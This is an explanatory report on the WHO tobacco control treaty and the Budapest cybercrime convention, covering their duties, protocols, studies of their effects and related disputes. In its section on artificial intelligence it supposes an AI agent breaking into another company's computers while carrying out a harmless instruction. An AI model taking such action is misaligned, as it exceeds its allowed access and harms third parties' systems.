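The Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (FCTC) is the first treaty that governments negotiated under the World Health Organization (WHO). Formal talks began in 1999, WHO's member states adopted the text in May 2003, and it entered into force in February 2005, after 40 ratifications. It had 183 parties in March 2026, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2026), an American advocacy group. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and Indonesia, one of the world's largest cigarette markets, has not signed.

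Unlike ozone or climate measures, a smoking ban in Ireland protects Irish bar staff whatever other countries do, so governments did not need a treaty to act, and many already had. The argument for a treaty was that tobacco companies, their advertising and smuggled cigarettes all crossed borders, and that health ministries in poorer countries were too weak to resist the industry alone. Two research teams have tried to measure the treaty's effect, and they disagree even about which countries benefited.

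### Shall, should and may

The FCTC is closer to a hybrid convention than the climate and biodiversity conventions are, because it contains some detailed duties with deadlines. The verbs in the treaty text (WHO, 2003) show how firm each duty is. In the article on packaging, health warnings "shall" cover at least 30 per cent of the main faces of a packet, "should" cover 50 per cent or more, and "may" include pictures. Each party must introduce the warnings within three years of the treaty taking effect for it. It must also end packaging that falsely suggests one product is less harmful than another, though the text gives "light" and "mild" only as examples of terms this may cover.

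Parties have five years to ban all tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship. A state whose constitution prevents a full ban, usually because it protects free speech, must apply restrictions instead. In 2025, 26 governments reported being in this position, and 21 of them had restrictions covering all such marketing, according to the WHO FCTC Secretariat's *Global progress in implementation of the WHO FCTC* (2025).

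The duty to protect people from tobacco smoke is binding but less exact. Article 8 requires parties to adopt "effective" measures for indoor workplaces, public transport and indoor public places, but it sets no deadline and leaves open whether a ventilated smoking room is enough.

The convention's text is weakest on tax. The World Bank had concluded in 1999 that higher taxes were the most effective way to reduce smoking, but finance ministries guard their control of taxation. The tax article affirms each party's sovereign right to set its own taxes. It provides that parties "should" take account of their health objectives and adopt measures that "may include" tax policies. The only firm duty is to report tax rates.

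States cannot enter reservations to the FCTC, which is unusual. But a party that ignores its duties faces no trade restriction, fine or loss of funding, and other parties can take it to arbitration only if it has agreed to that in advance.

### Guidelines, MPOWER and one protocol

The COP has added detail mainly through guidelines, and has adopted eight by consensus. The guidelines on smoke, for example, reject ventilation and smoking rooms and recommend full protection within five years. The guidelines are not binding in themselves, but the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids argues that parties must take them into account because the law of treaties obliges states to perform their duties in good faith.

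In 2008 WHO condensed the treaty's measures to reduce demand into a package called MPOWER. The letters stand for monitoring tobacco use, protecting people from smoke, offering help to quit, warning about the dangers, enforcing advertising bans and raising taxes. WHO grades every member state on each measure, whether or not it has joined the treaty. The top grade for tax goes to countries where taxes make up at least 75 per cent of the retail price, a threshold that is not in the convention. Bloomberg Philanthropies and the Gates Foundation have paid for much of the work in poorer countries.

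The FCTC's only protocol covers smuggling and other illicit trade. Negotiators expected it early, and a footnote in the 2003 text noted that talks could begin at once. The parties adopted it in November 2012, and it took effect on 25 September 2018, more than 15 years after the convention was adopted. It aims to secure the supply chain through licences and an international system for tracking packets, and to help police and customs services work together. Vanuatu became the 71st party in 2025, according to Tobacco Asia's *Countries strengthen illicit trade fight*, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol To Eliminate Illicit Trade In Tobacco Products* lists Yemen and Albania as later parties.

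Fewer than half of the convention's parties have joined the protocol on illicit trade, although they have a financial reason to. EnviroNews Nigeria's *UN treaty talks conclude with calls for cooperation* cites estimates that illicit trade makes up about 11 per cent of the tobacco market and that ending it would raise some $47 billion a year in tax. The convention also required parties to consider a second protocol, on cross-border advertising, but they have never adopted one.

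### Laws before and after ratification

The evidence that the treaty changed laws is fairly good. *Global Implementation of Tobacco Demand Reduction Measures* (Hiilamo and Glantz, 2021) compared the tobacco laws of 193 countries before the negotiations with those in 2018 and 2019. Most of the baseline came from the tobacco industry's internal files, because the companies had tracked these laws more closely than anyone else.

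| Measure | Countries with it, 1997–99 | Countries with it, 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|
| Picture warnings on at least half of the packet's main faces | 0% | 58% |
| Ban on advertising where tobacco is sold | 12% | 51% |
| Smoking ban in indoor offices | 7% | 45% |
| Smoking ban in pubs | 0% | 40% |
| Ban on tobacco sponsorship | 11% | 30% |
| Taxes of at least 75% of the retail price | 13% | 20% |

These are only before-and-after figures, so Hiilamo and Glantz also tested whether countries that ratified earlier were further ahead, controlling for income, the strength of the state and each country's initial laws. Each extra year since ratification multiplied the odds of an office smoking ban by 1.13 and the odds of picture warnings by 1.17. Over ten years, the odds of an office ban would rise by a factor of about 3.4 (1.13¹⁰). A country with a 20 per cent chance of having a ban (odds of 0.25)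 would then have a 46 per cent chance (odds of 0.85).

The link with advertising bans was weaker and could be due to chance. Each extra year since ratification was associated with slightly lower odds of taxes reaching the 75 per cent level, though this result was not statistically significant either. Hiilamo and Glantz suggest that governments may have concentrated on the articles with clear requirements and neglected the vague one on taxes.

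The governments that ratified first were probably the keenest on tobacco control, which could explain why they moved faster. But if keenness explained the whole pattern, early ratifiers should have been ahead on taxes as well. They moved faster only where the text was firm, which suggests that the treaty itself had some influence. However, Hiilamo and Glantz had no data on whether governments enforced these laws.

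### Two studies of smoking

Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, asked whether smoking fell faster once the treaty existed. They used data on cigarette consumption per adult from 1970 to 2015, drawn from national records of production, trade and sales, for 71 countries that together account for over 95 per cent of the world's cigarette consumption. They included non-members such as the United States and Indonesia because they were testing the treaty as a worldwide event that might influence countries that had not joined.

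They first ran an interrupted time series on the yearly change in consumption, to test whether the decline sped up after 2003. World consumption had been falling since about 1985, and they found no significant change in the rate of decline. They then predicted each country's consumption after 2003 from its economy, politics, tobacco industry and level of development, using pre-2003 relationships. By 2008 the average adult was smoking 150 more cigarettes a year than predicted, but this was well within the margin of error.

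To be statistically significant at the usual 95 per cent level, the gap would have had to exceed 364 cigarettes a year per adult, or about one a day, counting non-smokers as well as smokers. A moderate worldwide effect could therefore have gone undetected.

The averages also hid a difference between rich and poor countries. By 2013 adults in rich countries were smoking over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than the model predicted, while adults in low- and middle-income countries were smoking over 500 more. The interrupted time series showed no significant change in rich countries as a group, only a faster decline in Europe, so the rich-country figure depends on the forecasting model.

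Hoffman and colleagues suggest several reasons for the split. Countries joining the European Union had to adopt its tobacco rules, and rising incomes in Asia made cigarettes more affordable. Tobacco companies may also have responded to strict laws in rich countries by moving their marketing to places with weaker ones. If so, the treaty could have shifted some of the harm elsewhere, similar to carbon leakage under Kyoto. The team did not test this last idea directly, though *Where to next* (2025), from Hoffman's research group, the Global Strategy Lab, presents it as the explanation.

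Five years later Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues (2024), in *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention*, reached a much more favourable result. They studied people aged 10 to 24, because most lifelong smokers start by 25, and compared the ten years before and after ratification in 170 countries, treating China separately. Ten years after ratification, 11.2 per cent of young people smoked. This share was 7.5 per cent lower than the earlier trend implied, which was about 12.1 per cent, a difference of roughly one young person in 110. They also estimated 24 million fewer young smokers, with a margin of error from 0.4 million to 47.6 million, and 2 million more people aged 45 to 59 who had quit.

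The fall was 21.8 per cent in the 23 countries where the tax share of the price of the leading cigarette brand rose by at least 10 percentage points between 2008 and 2012, and 7.1 per cent in countries with smaller increases. Paraje and colleagues read this as evidence that the treaty works best when governments also raise taxes. But the treaty barely requires higher taxes, and Hiilamo and Glantz found no sign that ratifying it led to tax increases. Much of the extra fall may therefore be due to tax increases that governments would have made without the treaty.

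### Why they disagree

The two studies contradict each other on where smoking fell.

| | Hoffman and colleagues | Paraje and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they measured | Cigarettes per adult per year | Share of people aged 10–24 who smoke |
| Source | Records of production, trade and sales | Surveys, with a model filling the gaps |
| Assumed start of the effect | Adoption in 2003 | Each country's ratification |
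| Earlier trend | From 1970 | Ten years before ratification |
| World | No detectable change | 7.5% lower than trend, without China |
| Rich countries | Over 1,000 fewer than predicted | 11.5% higher than trend |
| Poorer countries | Over 500 more than predicted | 6.8% to 36.8% lower than trend, depending on income group |

The teams' results conflict partly because they measured different things. If incomes rise in a poor country, existing smokers may buy more cigarettes while fewer teenagers start smoking, so both results could be true there. Young people also make up a small share of smokers, and a drop in teenage smoking takes decades to reduce total sales much. The teams also studied different groups of countries. Only five of Hoffman's 41 low- and middle-income countries were in the poorest group, where Paraje's team found by far its largest effect.

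The earlier study's start date is probably not the main reason the two studies differ, although Paraje and colleagues blame it because only five countries ratified in 2003. Hoffman's team also ran the analysis from 1999 and from the year the treaty became binding on each country, and the results hardly changed. Paraje's team found similar results when it counted countries that had ratified before 2005 as starting in 2005. The objection to using data back to 1970 is stronger, because smoking trends in the 1970s are a poor guide to what would have happened after 2005 without the treaty.

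The data are a more serious problem for the favourable study. Its figures come from the Global Burden of Disease project, which draws on 3,625 surveys and uses a statistical model to estimate smoking in years and countries without them. Hoffman's team had rejected the project's figures because the modelling smooths out the sudden breaks that an interrupted time series is meant to find. Smoothing would tend to blur a real effect, but it also removes random noise, so a gradual change in the trend can look statistically certain. Paraje and colleagues acknowledge the risk and report similar results for the 65 countries with the most surveys, which is some reassurance, although those countries' figures come from the same model.

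The choice of trend line may matter most. Paraje and colleagues picked the best of five models for each group of countries, and some of these project a curved trend ten years ahead from only ten years of data. Suppose, with invented figures, that the share of young people who smoke starts at 20 per cent and falls slowly at first and then faster, reaching 18 per cent after ten years:

share = 20 − 0.02t², where t is the number of years since the start

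Ten years later this curve predicts 12 per cent, while a straight line fitted to the same ten years of data predicts about 16. If the true figure is 14, the treaty appears to have raised smoking by 2 points compared with the curve, but to have cut it by about 2 points compared with the straight line.

The results for rich countries seem to have a similar problem. The share of young people who smoked was 11.5 per cent above its projected trend, but the number of young smokers was 1.9 per cent below its trend. Both could be right only if the number of young people had fallen about 12 per cent short of its trend within a decade, which is hard to believe. Hoffman's forecasting model is also fragile, since it assumes that the link between income and smoking stayed the same for ten years during Asia's boom.

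China has about a third of the world's smokers, a state-owned tobacco industry and a seat at the COP. Paraje's world result would be weaker if it included China, because youth smoking there rose from 10.7 per cent at ratification to 13.1 per cent ten years later. Hoffman's world result stayed the same when China was left out.

### Comparing members with non-members

Neither study compared parties with non-parties. *The effect of WHO FCTC ratification and the implementation of MPOWER measures*, a 2025 conference abstract from Paraje's business school in Santiago and the University of Oxford, made that comparison using synthetic controls built from countries that never ratified. It concluded that, without the treaty, countries that had ratified by 2010 would have had 19 per cent (about 23 million) more young smokers ten years later. This is nearly the same as the earlier estimate, since 15.5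 per cent fewer smokers than projected is equivalent to about 18 per cent more without the treaty.

The agreement is encouraging, because the new method does not rely only on extending each country's own trend. But it has only about a dozen non-members to blend, including the United States, Indonesia, Cuba and Somalia, and no mixture of these is likely to resemble India or Germany closely. The abstract does not report how well the blends matched members before ratification. The treaty has also had some influence on non-members, since WHO grades them on MPOWER too, and this would make the treaty's effect look smaller than it was.

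Other published totals are much larger, but they measure something different. Lyle and Hendrie (2024), in *Global smoking-related deaths averted due to MPOWER policies*, estimate that MPOWER measures adopted between 2007 and 2020 led to 81 million fewer smokers and 28.3 million fewer deaths. They calculated these figures by taking the effect of each policy from earlier studies, mostly in rich countries, adjusting it for local conditions and multiplying it by the number of smokers. The figures also include the effects of laws that governments would have passed without any treaty.

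Hagen, Bhatt and colleagues, in *Report Reveals that Tobacco Control Treaty Progress is Slipping*, go further and credit the FCTC with 118 million fewer tobacco users. But smoking has also fallen sharply in the United States, which is not a party to the treaty, from about 21 per cent of adults in 2005 to under 12 per cent in 2022. Hagen and colleagues also report that the world was on course to miss its 2025 target by about 95 million people. The target was to cut tobacco use among people over 15 from 27.3 per cent in 2010 to 19.1 per cent in 2025.

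The FCTC probably led many countries to adopt smoking bans and picture warnings sooner, which modestly reduced smoking among young people. Rising incomes and the industry's marketing in Asia probably hid this effect in world cigarette sales. The evidence is better for the treaty's effect on policy than for its effect on smoking, which nobody has reliably estimated.

### Uruguay against Philip Morris

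The treaty has also helped governments defend their laws. In 2010 the cigarette company Philip Morris brought a claim against Uruguay through its Swiss subsidiaries, under an investment treaty between Switzerland and Uruguay. Uruguay had required health warnings on 80 per cent of the packet's main faces. It had also limited each brand to a single version, so that companies could not use different packet colours to suggest different levels of risk. Philip Morris argued that these rules had destroyed the value of its trademarks.

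The arbitrators rejected the claims in July 2016 and ordered the company to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's legal costs. One of the three dissented on some points. The tribunal accepted written submissions from WHO and the FCTC secretariat, and reasoned that a small country with limited resources could rely on the evidence gathered under the treaty instead of running its own studies. Both of Uruguay's rules went beyond the treaty's minimum, but the treaty expressly encourages stricter measures.

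The FCTC fared better in this arbitration than the Cartagena Protocol did at the World Trade Organization in 2006, when the panel declined to take the protocol into account because the complainants had not joined it. Switzerland had not ratified the FCTC either, but the arbitrators could still use it as a guide to what a reasonable health ministry might do, because that did not require Switzerland to be bound by it.

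*The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* (McHardy, 2021) describes the treaty as having been of "paramount importance" in Uruguay's defence. Uruguay might have won without it, since the arbitrators also relied on the general right of states to protect public health. But legal claims can deter governments even when they fail. New Zealand, for example, delayed plain packaging for several years while it waited for the outcome of similar challenges against Australia. A treaty that makes governments less likely to lose such cases may therefore influence their laws in ways that studies of smoking cannot isolate.

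### The peer review that almost nobody wanted

Parties must report regularly on what they have done to implement the convention, but 54 of the 183 did not submit a report in 2025. Nobody systematically checks the reports that do arrive. The WHO FCTC Secretariat's *Voluntary Implementation Peer Review and Support Mechanism* (2025) describes 15 years of attempts to change this.

In 2016 a group of experts proposed a committee of up to 15 independent members to examine about half of the parties' reports between one COP and the next. It would have looked for gaps, inconsistencies and breaches, and made non-binding recommendations. Many governments objected, partly because the committee would not consist of states. In 2018 the parties agreed to pilot a voluntary version, and 25 of them offered to take part. The permanent mechanism they adopted in 2024 was a remote exchange between pairs of volunteers,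 with no country visits and no money, and only the volunteers would see the findings.

The secretariat called for volunteers in September 2024, and four governments responded. One had confused the mechanism with a different programme. Two others withdrew after consultations, partly because they were neighbours who already discussed these matters with each other. This left one government, although the mechanism needs at least two participants.

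The low interest probably had as much to do with the scheme's design as with fear of scrutiny, since volunteering meant extra work for little return. The secretariat suggested either making review compulsory for all parties or ending the scheme. *Voluntary Implementation Peer Review and Support Mechanism* (2025), a briefing from the Global Alliance for Tobacco Control, a network of campaign groups, also favoured dropping the scheme and reconsidering a compulsory review. At COP11 in Geneva in November 2025, the parties only noted the secretariat's report.

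### E-cigarettes and nicotine pouches

The FCTC defines tobacco products as those made "entirely or partly" of leaf tobacco and meant for smoking, sucking, chewing or snuffing. The first modern e-cigarettes went on sale in China around 2004, about a year after states adopted that wording. E-cigarettes heat a liquid that usually contains nicotine but no tobacco leaf. Nicotine pouches, which users place under the lip, contain no leaf either.

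The definition covered one new product, heated tobacco devices, which warm a stick of real tobacco without burning it. The COP recognised them as tobacco products under the treaty in 2018, without any amendment. For e-cigarettes, it had only invited parties, in 2016, to restrict or prohibit them. Some governments and campaigners see the parties' general duty to adopt measures against "nicotine addiction" as a basis for regulating products that contain no tobacco.

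Countries have since taken opposite approaches to e-cigarettes. India and Brazil ban their sale, while the British government has paid for free ones to help smokers quit. In 2025, 91 governments reported that nicotine e-cigarettes were legally on sale, and 70 reported the same for pouches. Only 40 tested the contents of e-cigarettes, and 29 tested their emissions.

The dispute involves a real scientific question. Trials reviewed by Cochrane, an independent network of health researchers, show that e-cigarettes help more smokers to quit than nicotine patches or gum. Tobacco control groups point instead to the sweet flavours and bright colours that attract teenagers who have never smoked, and to the industry's past marketing of "light" cigarettes as safer. New Zealand's delegation to COP11 credited harm reduction, meaning less dangerous substitutes for smoking, with speeding up the country's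 decline in smoking since 2019, according to *“Ugly” COP11 Attacks THR, But Nations Avert Worst Damage* in Filter, a magazine sympathetic to that approach. New Zealand had also raised tobacco taxes steeply for a decade, so its experience does not settle the question. GATC gave the delegation its satirical "Dirty Ashtray" award.

*‘Unprecedented Levels of Industry Interference’ Stalls Decisions on New Tobacco Products* (Sassmannshausen, 2025) reports that delegates at COP11 considered two rival drafts. Brazil's draft encouraged governments to take further measures against nicotine addiction, while the one from Saint Kitts and Nevis was closer to the industry's case for harm reduction. After many hours of debate, the parties could agree on neither. They also failed to agree on rules for the contents of tobacco products, the other agenda item that might have covered flavours.

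The WHO FCTC Secretariat's *Decisions* (2025) lists 14 decisions from the meeting, none of which regulates the new products in member countries. The closest one calls for a ban on their use and sale at United Nations premises. Both unfinished items go to COP12 in Yerevan in 2027, according to the Council of the European Union's *WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (FCTC)* (2025).

Campaigners and officials blame the industry, and Sassmannshausen quotes a tobacco control expert who described the make-up of some delegations as "a bit out of control". But some governments sincerely believe that e-cigarettes save lives, and a ban on lobbyists would not change their minds.

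Even if the parties agreed, the process would be slow. FCTC annexes can contain only lists, forms and descriptive material, and changing them requires the same procedure as changing the treaty itself. A binding rule on e-cigarettes would therefore need an amendment or a second protocol. The COP can adopt either by a three-quarters vote if consensus fails, but an amendment takes effect only after two-thirds of the parties, 122 of the present 183, have accepted it.

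## Cybercrime: the Budapest Convention

The tobacco convention did not cover e-cigarettes because it defined tobacco products as those made from tobacco leaf. The Council of Europe avoided that kind of gap in its treaty on computer crime by describing what offenders do rather than the equipment they use. The Convention on Cybercrime opened for signature in Budapest in November 2001 and entered into force on 1 July 2004, according to Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime*.

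The Budapest Convention is best described as a hybrid rather than a pure framework convention, with most of its specific duties in the original text. That text defines offences and police powers in some detail, and leaves states discretion through reservations and their own legal safeguards. Two protocols followed, one on racist material (2003) and one on electronic evidence (2022).

### Offences and police powers

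The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001) requires parties to outlaw nine kinds of conduct when committed intentionally and "without right". It defines a computer system as any device that processes data automatically by running a program, which covers a smartphone or a cloud server as well as a desktop machine of 2001. Five of the offences show how the wording also covers later techniques.

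| Offence | Conduct | A later example |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal access | Entering a computer system without right | Logging in to a cloud account with a stolen password |
| Data interference | Damaging, deleting or altering data | Encrypting a hospital's files for ransom |
| System interference | Seriously hindering a computer by sending or altering data | Flooding a website from thousands of hijacked cameras |
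| Misuse of devices | Making or selling tools designed mainly for these offences | Renting out ransomware kits |
| Computer-related fraud | Causing a loss by manipulating data or systems for dishonest gain | Draining a cryptocurrency wallet |

Parties can narrow some of these duties. For example, a state may decide that access is a crime only if the intruder gets past a security measure. The convention permits only the reservations it lists, and each applies to a named provision. When New Zealand joined in 2025, it reserved the right not to allow interception of traffic data (records of who contacted whom and when) for offences that carry less than seven years in prison, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Cybercrime*. It also declined to extend its courts' jurisdiction to crimes that New Zealanders commit abroad.

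The police powers are just as specific. Authorities must be able to order a company to preserve data for up to 90 days at a time, make it hand data over, search and seize computers, and intercept communications in serious cases. These powers apply to any crime that leaves electronic evidence, so detectives can use them to get a murder suspect's messages. The safeguards are much less precise. Each party must provide "adequate" protection of human rights under its own law, with independent supervision where appropriate.

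### How a request crosses a border

Suppose ransomware shuts down a hospital in Portugal, and the attackers' commands come from a server rented in Canada. The server's logs may show who controlled it, but the hosting company may delete them within weeks. Under the convention, the Portuguese police can ask Canada to have the logs preserved quickly, then request the data itself through the slower process of mutual legal assistance.

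In the fast step, they call Canada's contact point, which every party must have available at all hours. Canada then orders the hosting company to preserve the logs for at least 60 days. If the logs show that the commands reached the server through a third country, Canada must quickly disclose enough traffic data to identify the provider there, so that Portugal can ask that country to preserve the provider's logs too.

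To read the logs, Portugal must send a formal request for mutual legal assistance, under which one country's authorities gather evidence for another's. Officials in both countries check the request, and a Canadian court will normally have to approve an order to the company. The logs stay preserved while Canada decides. Canada may refuse if it considers the offence political or believes that helping would harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests.

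In 2014 the Cybercrime Convention Committee, in which the parties meet, assessed mutual assistance and found that replies typically took six to 24 months. Police abandoned many requests, along with the investigations that depended on them. The assessment relied on governments' own reports and did not compare members with non-members, so it can't show whether the convention had made requests any faster. It does show that the convention's detailed duties did not remove the main source of delay. States must cooperate, but requests still pass through understaffed ministries and national courts.

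The Council of Europe's *The Convention on Cybercrime (Budapest Convention, ETS No. 185) and its Protocols* emphasises a less formal benefit, that hundreds of investigators and prosecutors get to know one another and can help in emergencies. This is plausible but hard to measure, and the Council is describing its own work.

### Two protocols

The first protocol requires parties to outlaw racist and xenophobic material distributed through computers. Most European governments wanted this in the convention itself, but the United States could not accept it because its constitution protects much of that speech. Moving the subject into a protocol let the United States ratify the main treaty in 2006. This clearly illustrates the advantage Phelan and Pillai see in the framework model, though it also meant the protocol bound fewer states. According to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures,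 ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026), 38 of the convention's 82 parties had joined the first protocol by 2 June 2026.

The second protocol deals with the move to cloud services, which the 2001 text handled badly. Once people kept their files and email there, evidence of an ordinary local crime was often held abroad, or in several countries at once. The Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* notes that police powers stop at the border and that only a very small share of reported cybercrime leads to a court decision.

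The parties began looking for a solution in 2012. In 2014, a year after Edward Snowden disclosed the extent of American surveillance, they concluded that a protocol letting police directly access foreign computers was not feasible. A working group on cloud evidence followed and, according to ICANNWiki, produced recommendations on mutual assistance and a guidance note on subscriber information, such as a customer's name and address. Under the note's interpretation of the convention, a party can order a company that offers services on its territory to hand over this information wherever the company stores it.

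Negotiations on the second protocol started in 2017, and it opened for signature in May 2022. It lets an investigator send an order for subscriber information directly to a provider in another member country (FCDO, *Second Additional Protocol*, 2022). It also creates a faster route through governments. The receiving state should serve the order on the provider within 45 days, and the provider then has 20 days to return subscriber information or 45 to return traffic data. The total is 65 or 90 days, compared with the six to 24 months that the committee found for ordinary requests.

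The protocol needs five ratifications to enter into force. By early October 2026 it had 52 signatures and four ratifications, from Serbia, Japan, Hungary and Costa Rica, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Tweede aanvullend protocol bij het Verdrag inzake de bestrijding van strafbare feiten*. Three of the four have limited its main innovation, direct orders to providers. Japan opted out of them. Hungary and Costa Rica accept them only if a prosecutor, a judge or another independent authority has issued or supervised the order, and both require foreign investigators to notify the Hungarian or Costa Rican authorities each time.

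Some of the states that hold the most data have meanwhile found other ways to obtain data from abroad. The United States has bilateral agreements with the United Kingdom and Australia that let police in one country order data directly from companies in the other, and in 2023 the European Union adopted its own law on such orders. This may explain why governments that signed the protocol have been slow to ratify it. Ireland, where several American technology companies run their European businesses, signed the convention itself in 2002 and still has not ratified it.

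### Guidance notes and artificial intelligence

Amending the convention is practically impossible, because an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it. The parties instead rely on the committee's guidance notes, which explain how the existing text applies to newer techniques, including botnets (networks of hijacked computers), denial-of-service attacks, election interference and ransomware. The notes create no new duties and need no parliamentary approval. They mainly help prosecutors and judges decide whether an old offence covers a new method, and they give both sides of a mutual assistance request the same interpretation.

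In June 2026 the committee took the same approach to artificial intelligence in a joint statement with the committee of a treaty on the sexual abuse of children. According to the Council of Europe's *Cybercrime@CoE Update* (2026), the statement describes the offences in both treaties as "technology-neutral" and as covering abuse images that people create, alter or distribute with AI. At the same meeting, the committee adopted a study, based on replies from 44 countries, of how the convention applies to cryptocurrencies and other virtual assets.

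The 2001 text firmly supports the statement, since it covers "realistic images" of children as well as photographs. Parties may opt out of that clause, however, and the United States accepted it only as far as its constitution allows, because in 2002 its Supreme Court had struck down a ban on wholly virtual images. The convention therefore covers AI-generated images without any change to its wording, but it does not require every party to outlaw all of them.

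The convention's requirement of intent may be harder to adapt. If a company's AI agent breaks into another firm's computers while carrying out a harmless instruction, no person may have intended the break-in. The convention's rule on company liability does not help much, because it also depends on an offence by a human being. A guidance note can interpret an offence but can't create one, so governments that wanted to cover this case would need national laws or another protocol. The committee has started a study of AI, cybercrime and electronic evidence, according to a Council of Europe work plan.

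### Laws that spread beyond the members

The evidence on national law comes from surveys the Council of Europe's cybercrime office has carried out since 2013. The latest, *The global state of cybercrime legislation 2013* (2026), covers all 193 UN members.

| Number of countries | January 2013 | January 2018 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer crime offences largely in place | 70 | 93 | 134 |
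| Police powers over electronic evidence largely in place | 50 | 74 | 104 |
| Used the convention as a guide or source | 124 | 142 | 164 |
| Had joined, signed or received an invitation to join | 57 | 71 | 97 |

The convention had 81 parties at the end of 2025, so at least 53 of the 134 countries whose laws included most of its offences were not bound by it. At least 67 countries had drawn on the text without having signed it or been invited to join. A detailed treaty can serve as a model law much better than a list of general principles can.

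These figures probably overstate the convention's influence. The office counts a country as using the text if some provisions of its law share the convention's structure or concepts, and "largely in place" does not mean full compliance. The office also runs training programmes that promote these laws, and another Council of Europe document presents the rise from 70 to 134 as the "direct legislative impact" of its work. But internet use grew enormously in those years, and most governments would have outlawed hacking anyway. The convention more likely shaped what the laws contain than whether countries passed them.

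In Africa, the number of countries with most of the offences in their laws rose from 6 to 34, while the number that had joined, signed or been invited to join the convention rose from 3 to 18. In Asia, only 8 of 42 countries had joined, signed or been invited, and 12 had most of the police powers in 2025, one fewer than in 2018. This pattern could mean that involvement in the treaty encourages legal change, but it could also reflect a selection effect, because governments usually bring their laws into line before they join. Training alone does not seem to have been enough, since 36 of the 42 Asian countries had taken part in the Council's activities.

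### Did attacks fall?

In a 2017 *MIS Quarterly* paper, Kai-Lung Hui, Seung Hyun Kim and Qiu-Hong Wang published the best-known estimate of the convention's effect on crime. They studied denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker floods a computer with traffic until it stops working. Victims rarely report these attacks, but some of the attacks leave traces that researchers can count.

In the type of denial-of-service attack studied, the attacker forges a random return address on each message. The victim's computer replies to those addresses, some of which belong to strangers and some to nobody. Researchers who monitor a large block of unused addresses receive some of these replies and can infer who is under attack. A block containing one in every 256 internet addresses would receive about 390 of 100,000 replies.

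The data covered attacks on 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008, when states were joining the convention at different times. Enforcing it reduced attacks by at least 11.8 per cent. There was no similar effect in countries that had made a reservation about international cooperation, which suggested to the team that attackers weigh the risk of a cross-border investigation. Attacks also moved to countries outside the treaty, which Hui's university presented as a reason for a unified international effort (HKUST, 2017).

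*Cyber Attacks* (Wang and Kim, 2009), an earlier working paper by two of the three researchers, found that joining the convention reduced attacks originating in a country by 16 to 25 per cent, based on 62 countries from 2003 to 2007. The two papers measure different things, but both point to a reduction.

Displacement complicates the later estimate, much as carbon leakage complicates estimates of Kyoto's effect. Suppose a member and a non-member each suffer 100 attacks a month, and attackers shift six of them from the member to the non-member. The member then has 94 attacks, 11 per cent fewer than the non-member's 106, although the total is still 200. The distortion is smaller if the displaced attacks are spread over many countries, but part of the 11.8 per cent could still be crime that moved.

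The finding about reservations is hard to explain by their legal effect. The convention permits only one reservation to its chapter on cooperation. It lets a state refuse to preserve data when the conduct is not a crime in both countries, but it does not apply to the convention's own offences, which include denial-of-service attacks. A state that made this reservation therefore had the same duty as any other to help with the attacks in the study. Perhaps attackers did not know this. More likely, the governments that made the reservation were less willing to cooperate in general. If so, part of the effect in the other countries may also reflect their governments' willingness to cooperate and not the treaty.

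Only about two dozen countries had joined by the end of 2008. Many of them were also carrying out a 2005 EU law that made attacks on computers a crime, which could bias the results, but the bias is limited because EU members that had not yet ratified the convention were carrying out the law too. The study also provides little evidence about later threats. Many newer denial-of-service attacks do not use random forged addresses, and there seems to be no comparable study of ransomware or online fraud. Internet crime losses that Americans reported to the FBI rose from $1.4 billion in 2017 to $16.6 billion in 2024, but nobody knows what they would have been without the convention.

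Direct police action can have a larger effect, at least briefly. In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 websites that sold denial-of-service attacks and charged some of the people behind them. Recorded attacks worldwide fell by about a third for at least ten weeks. British and Dutch police helped. Their countries were parties to the convention, but as close allies of the United States they would probably have cooperated without it.

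The convention probably deterred some attacks on its early members, though the effect may have been smaller than the published estimate. There is stronger evidence that it gave many countries a common set of offences.

### The states that refused

The Council of Europe wrote the convention with the United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa taking part. Other countries can join only if all existing parties agree to invite them, and they must accept the text as it stands. India, Russia and China objected to a supposedly global treaty that they had not negotiated. Russia belonged to the Council until 2022, but rejected one clause as a violation of sovereignty. The clause lets police in one participating country open data stored in another without asking its government, if a person with lawful authority over the data consents. Indian security officials were also wary of sharing data with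 foreign agencies.

This objection has lost some force. Seychelles and Kazakhstan joined in September and October 2026, bringing the total to 84, although the convention will not bind them until early 2027. By this count, 39 of the 84 are outside the Council of Europe. Brazil joined in 2022 after holding out for a long time, and Nigeria joined the same year. New members sit on the committee and can help negotiate later protocols, but they still can't reopen the original text.

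Russia's absence limits the convention more than one missing member normally would, because many ransomware gangs work from there. In January 2022 Russia arrested members of one such gang, REvil, after an American request, but this cooperation ended when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine the next month. China, Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar are not parties either, and the last three host many of the compounds where criminals run online scams.

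Human rights groups have a different complaint, first made while the convention was in draft. The convention spells out what police must be able to do but mostly leaves safeguards to each state. In most of Europe the European Court of Human Rights provides a further check, but elsewhere there may be none. Tunisia, for example, issued a cybercrime decree in 2022 that punishes spreading "false news" with up to five years in prison, and courts have jailed journalists and lawyers under it. The convention did not cause the decree, since it does not require any such offence, and its other members may refuse to help with political cases. But the decree did not prevent Tunisia from joining in March 2024.

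### The rival United Nations convention

Russia took its case to the United Nations, where the General Assembly voted in December 2019 to start work on a new cybercrime treaty. The vote was 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, and the United States and the European Union were opposed. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* reports that Russia wanted the treaty to cover extremism, subversion and discrediting the authorities, but got one that mostly covers hacking and fraud. The General Assembly adopted the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime by consensus in December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025.

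Its core offences closely follow the Budapest text, but it adds others, such as grooming children online and sharing intimate images without consent. States must also help one another collect electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. A government that imposes such sentences for criticising its leaders could therefore ask other states for a dissident's messages. Rights activists and technology companies fear disproportionate surveillance that governments could use for repression, according to heise online's *Unlimited Evidence Gathering*.

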